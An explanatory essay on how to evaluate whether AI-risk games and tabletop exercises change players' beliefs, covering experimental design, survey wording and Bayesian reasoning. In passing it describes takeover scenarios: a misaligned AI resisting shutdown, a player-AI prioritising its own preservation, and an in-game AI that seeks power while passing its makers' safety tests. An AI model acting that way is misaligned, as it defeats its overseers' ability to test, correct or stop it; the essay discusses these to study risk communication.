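# Measuring whether games and simulations about AI risk change what players believe

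## AI-risk simulations and the question an evaluation must answer

An AI-risk simulation is a game, role-play or interactive model in which a person's choices change how a scenario about artificial intelligence unfolds. Some are played alone in a web browser, and others by a dozen people around a table for an afternoon. Researchers have staged them since at least 2017, when three people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, acted out a future with advanced AI. Many designers hope that players will leave with different beliefs about AI or a better understanding of the arguments. To find out whether that happens, evaluators must decide which beliefs to ask about and estimate how players would have answered if they had never played.

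Most of these games are about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe loss of human control. The usual argument starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a system, adjusting it until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it can behave well in training while having goals that nobody intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned. While it is less capable than its developers, they can correct it or switch it off. A system that plans better than they do, and that can help build still more capable successors, might prevent this, because a shutdown would keep it from achieving its goals. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, writes that he and many others in the field believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Other specialists reject different steps of this argument,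 and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed them about the reasons. P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability that a person gives for an AI catastrophe.

### Five kinds of simulation

In 2018 researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a modification, or mod, of Civilization V, a strategy game in which the player leads a people from prehistory to the space age. The mod adds a superintelligent AI that can win the game for its discoverer or destroy humanity if players neglect safety research. Anyone who owns the original game can download the mod and play alone against computer-run rivals, usually for several hours. In CSER's announcement, Shahar Avin, who managed the project, called games "an excellent way to deliver a complex message to a wide audience". He also said in MIT Technology Review's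 *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* that his team wanted to test its own understanding of the concepts and see how players respond when they make the decisions. According to a review of the mod on the games website Rock Paper Shotgun, CSER hoped above all to reach people who find the scenario far-fetched.

Avin also conceived Intelligence Rising, a strategy role-play for four to twelve people that takes about four hours. Players act as elected officials, technology executives and their advisers, and each round represents two years. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page gives three purposes: to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students, to teach them lessons from AI governance research, and to study how they think about such a future. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and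 Fox (2020) described an early version with slightly different aims: training AI developers and policy professionals, and exploring possible futures. They had tried it at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Organisations book the game as a workshop, and its players have included doctoral students in AI and staff at leading AI laboratories. In the Axios article *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Ross Gruetzemacher said he would like to bring it to officials in Washington. He also said that attempts at a much shorter version had failed and that online players tend to get distracted by email, which limits how widely the format can spread.

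The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, runs a crisis exercise based on *AI 2027*, its 2025 forecast of AI systems speeding up their own development until they surpass people. Adler's session had about a dozen people. He played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity if forced to choose. The stated aim was to help participants understand the dynamics of rapid AI development and handle them better if they come. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance announced its own *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* as a ticketed evening in a community space, lasting three to four hours with turns of about 30 minutes. The format has therefore spread beyond official circles, although SHRM, the American human-resources association, also lists experts and policymakers among the 200 or more people who have taken part.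 In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project looked for a developer to build an online version that "millions of people" might eventually play.

The American research organisation RAND uses its policy game, Infinite Potential, to prepare institutions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each exercise lasts two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which players form a mock committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. The players are specialists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen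 and colleagues, 2026) reports on 119 participants drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and RAND's synthesis of 26 games collects players' views on what governments and other institutions would need. Because the players are there to supply information, a session could serve its purpose without changing any of their minds about how likely a catastrophe is. The Viral Uplift scenario also deals largely with people who misuse AI to create a virus, so a question about misaligned AI would be a poor test of it.

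Browser pieces are the easiest to share with strangers. Some are explainers, short interactive lessons such as the AI Explorables that *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested. Others are closer to games. The Choice Before Us, which anyone with the link can play, puts one player in charge of a small AI laboratory with a close rival. Its designer, Nick, doesn't say in *A browser game about AI safety* how long it takes to play. He made it for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, and hopes people will send it to friends and relatives who have heard of AI alignment but don't see why it matters. "Sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't", he writes. A researcher could test that claim by comparing games with essays.

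### Four things a game might change

Designers tend to talk about raising awareness, which could mean at least four outcomes. A belief is something players take to be true, and a risk estimate is one such belief expressed as a number. Worry is how much AI risk troubles them. Understanding is what they can explain or answer correctly, regardless of how they feel about it. Policy support is what they want governments or companies to do.

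A session can change a player's estimate of AI risk, worry, understanding or policy support without changing the others. A hypothetical player, Dana, starts by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% and rating her worry at 3 out of 10. She answers 4 of 10 questions about the argument correctly and marks 4, the midpoint, on a seven-point scale of support for licensing AI companies. If a fellow player whose judgement she respects says his estimate is 20%, she might defer to him and raise hers to 15%, but feel no more worried, explain the argument no better, and still expect companies to dodge any licence. A different session might have an ending she keeps thinking about at night, which raises her worry to 7 while her estimate stays at 5%. With a good facilitator, she might answer 9 of the 10 questions correctly but still reject the argument because she thinks engineers would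 catch a misaligned system in testing. Or she might play a minister, watch the companies in the game cut corners, and move to 6 on licensing because she is concerned about fraud and privacy, while her views on catastrophe stay the same.

Researchers can separate these outcomes with quite simple instruments. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) studied a party game about generative AI. Ten groups of three answered seven open questions before and after playing, and the researchers graded each answer as accurate (1), showing no clear understanding (0) or flawed (−1), so becoming frightened would not in itself raise a player's score. The trial in *Thinking Like a Scientist* combined questions about AI scenarios with 18 items on which people rated their own abilities, such as assessing the limitations of an AI. Such self-ratings measure confidence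 as well as competence, so they cannot replace the scenario questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and recorded separately the probability they gave for AI existential risk, their confidence in that estimate, and the priority they gave the problem. Noah Wilson also reported concern and policy support separately in a pilot study of a three-minute article on superintelligence. After reading it, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The similarity of these percentages does not show that the same readers changed their views on both.

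### What would the player have believed anyway?

Suppose Dana gives 5% on Monday, plays on Wednesday and gives 15% on Friday. Her belief change, the difference between her two answers to the same question, is ten percentage points. But the newspapers that week were full of a story about an AI accident, and without the game she would have said 12% on Friday. The game then accounts for three points of the ten. In the notation that statisticians use, Y(1) is her answer if she plays and Y(0) is her answer if she does not, and the effect of the game on Dana is

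Y(1) − Y(0) = 15 − 12 = 3 percentage points.

A researcher can never observe both numbers for the same person. Dana played, so a real study could not observe the 12% she would have given on Friday had she not played. Her Monday answer is a poor substitute because it leaves out the effect of the newspapers and everything else that happened before Friday. The researcher can't simply use the answers of people who stayed at home either, because someone who buys a ticket for an evening about AI takeover, and perhaps does the recommended reading beforehand, probably differed from them already.

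Random assignment solves this problem for groups, though not for Dana herself. The researcher recruits people who are all willing to play and randomly chooses who gets the simulation. The two groups are then alike on average, including in age, politics and prior worry, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. They also live through the same week of news. The comparison group's average can therefore stand in for what the players would have said without the game. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

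In a hypothetical study of 200 people, 100 play a game and 100 form a comparison group. Afterwards, the average risk estimate is 18% among players and 12% in the comparison group, so the treatment effect is 6 percentage points. Whether that is large depends partly on how much people's answers vary anyway. If the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average, is 20 points, the effect size is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 SD. Expressing the effect in standard deviations lets readers compare it with a result from a seven-point scale.

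A different sample of 200 people would have given a somewhat different result, and the confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.5 to 11.5 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true average effect. The result of this trial is compatible with a game that has almost no effect and with one that nearly doubles the average estimate. With 400 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between about 3 and 9 points.

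Researchers have already used this design on related subjects. *Thinking Like a Scientist* compared an interactive explainer with static material and a basic control group. In the expert survey, software randomly assigned each participant one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario and, as a baseline, a WIRED article on AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. However, no published randomised trial appears to have measured how an AI-risk game affects players' beliefs about AI catastrophe. CSER surveys the players of Intelligence Rising before and after a session, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) announced a forthcoming evaluation of the game's effect on them.

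A treatment effect also depends on what the comparison group did. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, one about science funding and one about satellites, with a personalised simulation that people write together with an AI system. The simulation made the risks feel closer by 0.80 and 0.90 SD compared with writing about an unrelated topic, but by only 0.36 and 0.38 SD compared with reading an expert's story about the same risk. The larger figures include the effect that any decent account of the risk would have had. Attitudes to policy changed less consistently than the feeling of closeness.

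### Reach, persuasion and accuracy

People who ask whether a game "works" may want to know how many people it reached, whether it persuaded them, or whether it left them with more accurate views. A team that hopes for millions of players has reason to count visits and completed games. Funders need those counts too, but can't decide what to fund from them alone. A funder could defend paying for either a workshop that shifts the policy views of twelve officials by 0.5 SD or a website that shifts those of 100,000 visitors by 0.02 SD. Choosing between them requires an estimate of each one's treatment effect and a judgement about whose views matter. Funders do not always ask for such estimates. In the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest for educational work on superintelligence that accepted video games, a panel of judges chose the five prizewinners by vote.

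Some projects openly aim to persuade. *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, for example, proposes to "increase society's estimate of p(doom)". The AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American campaign group, offers a chatbot rather than a game, but its figures show the kind of evidence a campaign may present to donors. About 5% of the people who see its best advertisements click on them, which measures reach. Users rate how helpful the conversation was from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"), and the average is 4.46. The group interprets this as users moving nearly halfway to a complete change of mind. Neither figure measures whether users could explain the argument afterwards or name a weak point in it.

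A sceptic can accept that a game changed players' beliefs and still doubt that it improved them. If players' risk estimates rise from 5% to 15%, someone who thinks the true risk is around 1% will see harm, and someone who thinks it is 50% will see progress. No experiment on players can settle which of them is right, because nobody knows the correct probability. A sceptic also has reason to distrust games as a medium, since the goals of entertainment and realism conflict. Nick says that his game is not a simulation and that he made trade-offs for fun. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a designer hesitates between giving each faction its own victory conditions and having none, which feels more "scientific" but leaves the designer dissatisfied. If a game with a cheerful ending, based on equally thin evidence, lowered risk estimates by as much as a grim one raised them, the sceptic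 could fairly say that players were responding to the ending. Measuring a rise in the average estimate cannot answer that objection. An evaluator has to test what players understand and whether they can tell a well-supported claim about AI from a poor one.

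## How a game's rules put an argument to the player

Before testing whether players understood a game's argument, an evaluator has to work out what the argument is. A game designer can make much of it through rules, rather than stating it as an essayist would, by deciding what players may do, what they give up to do it and what counts as winning. In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Ian Bogost (2008) called this procedural rhetoric, the use of processes to persuade.

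One of Bogost's examples is the McDonald's Videogame, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria. The player runs a burger company, from the pastures to the head office, and soon runs short of grazing land. To get more, the player has to bribe a local governor, bulldoze rainforest or clear indigenous settlements. Environmentalists complain, but the player can pay for lobbying to quiet them. A player who avoids such methods can't succeed for long, and so discovers the designers' claim that the fast-food business depends on corruption. Bogost calls everything players can do under a game's rules its possibility space, and thinks players find the game's meaning by exploring that space. What the designers leave out also matters, because even a skilled player can't build an honest, prosperous burger company if the rules don't allow one.

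Anyone who modifies an existing game also inherits the claims built into its rules. *Cultural Success in Civ V* notes that a player of the original Civilization V can win by persuading other peoples to buy blue jeans and listen to pop music, even when playing as Carthage. The game also has a fixed technology tree, so every people discovers the same things in much the same order. Adding superintelligence to that tree makes it one more invention for an advanced civilization to reach, although some sceptics about AI risk doubt that anyone will build it.

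In his book *Persuasive Games*, Bogost also argues that videogames have a unique persuasive power. That is a claim about players, so analysing a game's rules can't establish it. In America's Army, a recruiting game that the US Army released in 2002, a player who turns a weapon on the drill sergeant goes straight to a military jail. More than 600,000 people completed the game's basic training under that rule within six months, but we can't tell from that number whether any of them came to think better of the chain of command.

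### The Civilization V mod

CSER's mod replaces the usual scientific victory, in which a player launches a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. Under the new rules, as Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer explains them, players build research centres to accumulate AI research points, and the first to collect enough wins. But every research centre, whoever owns it, also adds to a single AI risk counter. Safety centres slow the counter, though players can start AI research long before they have the technology to make it safe. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everyone loses.

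Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 20 research centres and each adds one point a turn, so the counter reaches 800 and disaster strikes on turn 40. If a cautious player closes all five of their own centres, the other 15 still bring the disaster by about turn 53. Closing them also lets someone else win the race. Enough safety centres to halve the original rate would delay the disaster until turn 80. A player who works this out has met three of the designers' claims: everyone shares the danger, one country achieves little by holding back alone, and safety research works. According to CSER's summary of a talk by Avin, players can also negotiate AI treaties with each other, so the designers don't treat the race as inevitable.

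The rules contain much less about why a superintelligence would turn on its makers. Rock Paper Shotgun's *The creator of the Civilization V superintelligence mod on AI safety* (2018) describes the AI as a technology that can end the game for everyone, not as an opponent, so it has no goals for players to observe. Press coverage can fill that gap with a different argument. Gizmodo described the mod as a race to stop Skynet, the malevolent computer of the *Terminator* films, whereas researchers who worry about AI usually fear a competent system with the wrong goal. The mod explains the reasoning in its in-game encyclopedia, but Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer noticed those entries only after finishing. A player could easily learn that research centres are dangerous without learning why, so an evaluator would have to ask about the two separately.

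The reviewer's main objection was that players can see the threshold. With the counter at 500, they know they have 300 points left and can plan around that. AI developers have no such counter, and the reviewer considers this uncertainty the strongest reason to start safety work early. The reviewer conceded that a long game that ended suddenly at an unknowable point wouldn't be much fun. Still, a player might reasonably conclude from the counter that governments will see the danger coming and stop in time, which is close to the opposite of what many safety researchers believe. A questionnaire could check for this by asking players whether developers would know that a system was about to become uncontrollable.

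Mike Cook, who created the game-making AI Angelina, objected to a different rule. In a blog post quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, he pointed out that rogue AI always takes over unless players prevent it. The designers could have made this outcome uncertain. He also worried that Cambridge's name would lead players to take the message more seriously than an amateur's. If so, some of any belief change would come from trust in the university, and an evaluator could measure how much by hiding the name from half the players.

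People who defend the view that disaster is the default outcome rely on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer summarises. According to Bostrom, almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to pursue certain other goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. The reviewer borrows an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a machine has to fill a cauldron with water. Even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it has a reason to use spare resources to become slightly more certain. The reviewer finds this persuasive but acknowledges that it is far from a scientific consensus, and that even Bostrom hesitates to say firmly that doom is the default. Players couldn't work the argument out from the mod's rules, which don't include a machine that pursues a goal, so they have to take the premise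 on trust or read the encyclopedia.

Players may also miss the rest of the argument. CSER wanted them to feel the tension between getting ahead and keeping everyone safe, but Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer never felt it. The reviewer was playing on a fairly easy setting, far ahead of the neighbours in technology, and so had no use for military AI, which would have raised the counter, and could wait for safety centres. Another player on a harder setting might have raced and lost. Because two people can play the same mod and encounter different arguments, an evaluator should record what happened in each game as well as what each player believed at the end.

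In tabletop exercises, dice and facilitators decide some things that written rules would otherwise cover. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* is by a designer who had tried The Endgame, a role-play for about 40 people by D. Scott Phoenix. The designer describes players relying on the game master to allow or refuse their plans, because the game set no explicit limit on what a faction could do in a turn. In the designer's own version, the AI's abilities would compound until it became virtually unstoppable, and the other players would not know what they were, which avoids the problem of the visible counter. The designer rejects an even contest between humanity and the AI as "boring and unhelpful", and worries that including only two states, the United States and China, might presuppose conflict between them. Each of these choices makes some endings more likely before play begins.

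Dice can make an outcome possible rather than certain, as Cook wanted. In the *AI 2027* exercise, a dice roll helps determine whether the AI shares human values. But the designers still choose the odds. If four faces of a die produced a misaligned AI and two a friendly one, the designers would be claiming that the chance of misalignment is two in three, and players who saw only one roll could not check that claim.

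### What an ending is evidence of

One participant in the AI Futures Project's exercises played two versions and saw opposite results. In one, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the AIs won easily even though the Chinese government had those qualities, with everyone else behaving roughly as people expect them to.

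The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States was ahead, and if talks failed it could carry on and probably win the race, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was in the lead and didn't care about the risk of takeover. The probability of a real catastrophe was the same after both sessions, so neither ending could measure it directly. At most, the endings support the claim that a pause is much easier to arrange if the leading country wants one, and one session of each version is thin evidence even for that. Another person involved thought China could have played more boldly, and the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

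Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more exact account of how much an ending should matter. Call the world dangerous if advanced AI will cause a catastrophe in it, and safe otherwise. After a session that ends in takeover, a player should revise the odds of a dangerous world like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(takeover in the game, if the world is dangerous) ÷ P(takeover in the game, if the world is safe).

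The likelihood ratio is the probability of a takeover ending if the world is dangerous, divided by its probability if the world is safe. Suppose a player starts with a 10% estimate that the world is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the designers' rules produce a takeover in 70% of sessions whatever the real world is like, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9, and the ending should not change anyone's estimate. If a takeover instead has a probability of 0.6 in a dangerous world and 0.3 in a safe one, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

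A game's rules don't change with the state of the world, so a ratio of 2 would have to come from the people who design or play it. Designers who have studied real AI systems might write harsher rules if those systems really are dangerous. Former officials might negotiate in the game as they would in office. Strangers playing a browser game with invented rates can tell one another much less about the future.

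If a takeover ending counts as evidence, a peaceful ending must count too. With the same probabilities, a session without a takeover has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.7, so the player's estimate should fall from 10% to about 6%. Before the session, the player should put the probability of a takeover at 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33. Weighted by these probabilities, the average of the player's later estimates, 18.2% after a takeover and 6.0% without one, is 0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0%, which is 10% again. Players therefore can't expect the ending to raise their estimates. If estimates rise as much after peaceful sessions as after disastrous ones, something other than the ending has raised them. A trial that deliberately varies the ending could test this properly.

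Designers can reasonably reply that Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who has already seen everything that follows from their beliefs, and no real person has. Dana, the hypothetical player from the previous section, may already believe that AI companies compete fiercely and that careful testing takes months, but may never have noticed that these two facts together give every company a reason to test less. If she runs a company in the game, she might notice this in the second round. Her estimate could then reasonably rise even if the session ends peacefully, because she has learned about an incentive that exists outside the game.

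The participant in the two AI Futures exercises seems to have learned this way. In "Optimal China", the American companies' safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits, so it passed the tests. The participant came away thinking that researchers lack good tests for power-seeking and persuasion, but doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. Judging each mechanism separately in this way is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole scenario because of how it ended.

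Villareale, Fox and Zhu (2024), in *Can Games Be AI Explanations?*, examined how existing simulation games could answer various questions about a complex system. In a farming game, players discover how the economy works by changing something and watching the result. In The Sims 4, by contrast, players can see why a character is unhappy from a coloured chart. The study analysed the games' designs and did not test players, but an evaluator could use its categories to write questions for them. "What if" questions are especially useful, because a good one describes a case that never came up in play. After people play the Civilization mod, a researcher could ask them what would happen if safety research took twice as long, or if a new country joined the race, which someone who remembers only that the counter reached 800 would have trouble answering.

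This reply is limited because designers write the mechanisms as well as the endings. A player who sees an AI talk its way into power learns only that the game allows it. Finding out whether a real system could do the same requires evidence from outside the game.

### Other ways a session could change someone's mind

Players might also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with mechanisms. In Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, several such reasons are hard to separate. He had to pursue the goals of a misaligned AI, and says this gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as one. Two people playing the US President and his chief of staff sat across the table, and a man representing the whole field of AI safety sat beside him. The players drew on experience in areas such as AI and national security, and a facilitator from the *AI 2027*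 team guided them. Adler was already worried about misalignment, so he must already have known the basic argument.

Playing a role may change what a person notices. Someone who has to keep an AI running for three hours might more easily see why it would avoid a shutdown. The role can also mislead. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his, so a player who easily beat a human opponent might underrate the danger. A scenario that feels concrete and close could make players more worried without teaching them anything. Group discussion exposes players to other people's reasons and to pressure to agree. In a debriefing, players step out of their roles and discuss with the facilitator what happened and how far it resembles reality.

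Each route leads to different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one part of a session at a time.

| Route | Comparison | Prediction if the route matters |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing mechanisms | The same story with and without choices that reveal the incentives to race | Players answer "what if" questions better, and those who improve most also change their estimates most |
| Taking a role | Randomly assigned roles at the same table | People who play the AI change their views on shutdown more than people who play ministers |
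| Vividness | The same rules with plain text or with sound, images and named characters | Worry rises more than understanding and may fade within weeks |
| Group discussion | The same game alone or in a group | Answers at each table move closer together, in a direction that depends on who is there |
| Debriefing | A random half of the players answer the questions before the debriefing and the rest after it | The second half change more, especially on points that the facilitator raised |

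Roles are probably the easiest to test in an exercise like Adler's, since the organisers can assign them at random. Everyone hears the same arguments and sees the same ending, so those can't explain an average difference between people who played the AI and people who played ministers. However, the person playing the AI may speak more than the others, so researchers would need to record how much each person speaks.

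Discussion needs a different kind of analysis because it can change every player's view without changing the average. Suppose three players arrive with risk estimates of 5%, 10% and 45% and leave with 15%, 20% and 25%. The average is 20% both times, so a researcher who compared only averages would report no change in belief.

Some routes may work better in combination. For example, playing a game without a debriefing might improve understanding by 0.1 SD, and discussing a written version of the same scenario might also improve it by 0.1 SD, while playing the game and then discussing it might improve it by 0.5 SD. The separate effects add up to only 0.2 SD, so the other 0.3 SD comes from doing both. To detect this, researchers need four randomly assigned groups: one that plays, one that discusses, one that does both and one that does neither. With only the last two groups, they would find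 the 0.5 SD improvement but couldn't tell whether the game was necessary.

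## Turning beliefs about AI risk into survey answers

To compare any of these groups, researchers have to ask players what they believe, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Someone writing a question about AI existential risk must decide what counts as a catastrophe, when it must happen by, what to assume about the years before then, and what form the answers should take.

Researchers have made these choices very differently. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, polled the American public for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It also surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted a question from that survey for the audience at Harvard. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) let people name the threats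 themselves.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | "humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered" | None | "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology" | Text box, slider or buttons |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | None | A number in the respondent's own writing |
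| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The same words as in the expert survey | None | "companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" | One of seven ranges |
| Elsey and Moss | "the extinction of humanity" | "in the next 100 years" | None | Three causes in the respondent's own words |

Extinction is a fairly clear event, but "substantially disempowered" can be read in many ways. One person might picture AI systems keeping humans as people keep zoo animals, and another a country where most workers have lost their jobs and their political influence. If a game makes the second picture come to mind more easily, players could give a higher number without changing their view of extinction. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra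 Karger says that he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) spent about six months on definitions for a forecasting tournament. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. FRI gave its forecasters about three pages on what an AI catastrophe meant. Few players will read three pages after a four-hour exercise, but two sentences can answer the most common questions, such as whether to count a dictator who uses AI to stay in power forever.

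The deadline also matters a great deal. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that 395 people in the United States gave median estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years. Karger describes a group of AI-risk sceptics who put the risk for this century at around 0.1%, but said 30% when FRI asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the event to include an AI system killing half of humanity. A question with no deadline can miss most of what an exercise like *AI 2027* might teach. If a player used to expect a takeover in 300 years and now expects one in 10 years, her answer to a question with no deadline may not change.

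Asking for a year instead of a probability doesn't solve this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI experts how likely a milestone was by a given year, and asked others by what year it would reach a given probability. Logically, the two versions should produce the same forecasts, but they didn't, and the researchers averaged them. An evaluator who switches versions between the first questionnaire and the second could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the game.

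### What the question tells people to assume

The assumption that companies go unimpeded removes the respondent's beliefs about governments from the answer. Dana, the hypothetical player who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, might have reached that number as follows. She thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will restrain AI companies, a 2% risk of catastrophe if they do and a 12% risk if they don't:

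0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%.

She then plays a minister whom the companies ignore, and lowers her estimate of the chance of restraint to 30%. Her overall estimate should rise to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%. If the researcher asks her to assume that nobody restrains the companies, she will say 12% both times, and the study will find no belief change. This unimpeded version of the question better measures whether players think the technology itself is dangerous, but it would miss the main lesson of an exercise about treaties and regulators.

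The condition also makes results harder to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the condition may have pushed its estimates above those in the expert survey, which did not include it. AI Impacts' "if humanity develops very advanced AI" similarly raises the answers of people who doubt that anyone will. Someone who gives a 10% risk under that condition, but only a 40% chance of the condition being met, has an overall estimate of about 4%.

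Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a more basic objection to the expert survey, which he declined to take after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. A randomised trial gives some protection against this effect because players and non-players read the same wording. The difference between the groups can still be informative, but a claim about the level of belief, such as "players now put the risk at 20%", has no such protection.

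### Percentages and "1 in X"

Many people use small probabilities loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put that risk at about 15%.

FRI had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of unlikely events and their probabilities, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The second survey also asked for answers as "1 in X" rather than as percentages, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the format. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities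 from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger says respondents may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be telling the researchers that they think the risk is tiny. In the second case, neither median should be read as a literal estimate.

Examples might still help people say what they mean. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, but researchers can run the same test on many people, using many events with known frequencies, and adopt whichever format produces the most accurate answers.

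*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for risks below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some readers conclude that 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Using one denominator throughout, such as 50 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, avoids that mistake. Words can help too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) tested an answer scale with both numbers and verbal expressions, and placed the words near the numbers rather than directly beside them because they weren't meant as translations of the numbers.

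### The AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts poll is especially useful because it combined several answer formats with an attempt to change people's minds. It surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person gave a risk estimate, read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second risk estimate. Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and the eleventh was a control about AI making a substantial contribution to music production.

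In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points, from starting estimates with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, tossing a coin for each person would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly 7% of the time.

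In AI Impacts' first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many of those who lowered them said they found the argument fairly compelling. That round listed counterarguments under each argument. AI Impacts removed them in two later rounds, and estimates rose overall. The group now thinks the counterarguments caused the drop, which is plausible, but it compared separate rounds of a poll instead of randomly assigning counterarguments within one round. If the group is right, a debriefing in which the facilitator fairly presents the case against AI risk might lower players' estimates while improving their understanding, and an evaluator who looked only for a rise would call the session a failure.

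Before reading any arguments, people who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates than those who used a slider or a text box. Two of the buttons were labelled "<1%" and "1–5%", and AI Impacts suspects that these made low answers seem more acceptable. People with a slider also changed their answers more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select a number like 37% again without remembering it. People changed their answers about as much with buttons as with text boxes. This surprised AI Impacts, because a single button could cover everything from 5% to 25% and would hide small changes within that range.

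With buttons, the analyst also has to turn a range back into a number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, the square root of the lower end times the upper end, which makes 5–25% count as about 11%, while the midpoint is 15%. If someone moves from "1–5%" to "5–25%", the rise is 9 points using geometric means and 12 using midpoints, but the person may have only gone from 4% to 6%.

Asking people how compelling they find an argument is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changes their beliefs. AI Impacts introduced its music argument, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, although it described no threat. Only two of the eleven arguments did worse at raising participants' estimates, yet only two were rated more compelling, on a scale where every argument averaged between 2 and 3. Perhaps people were agreeing that AI will change music.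 One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

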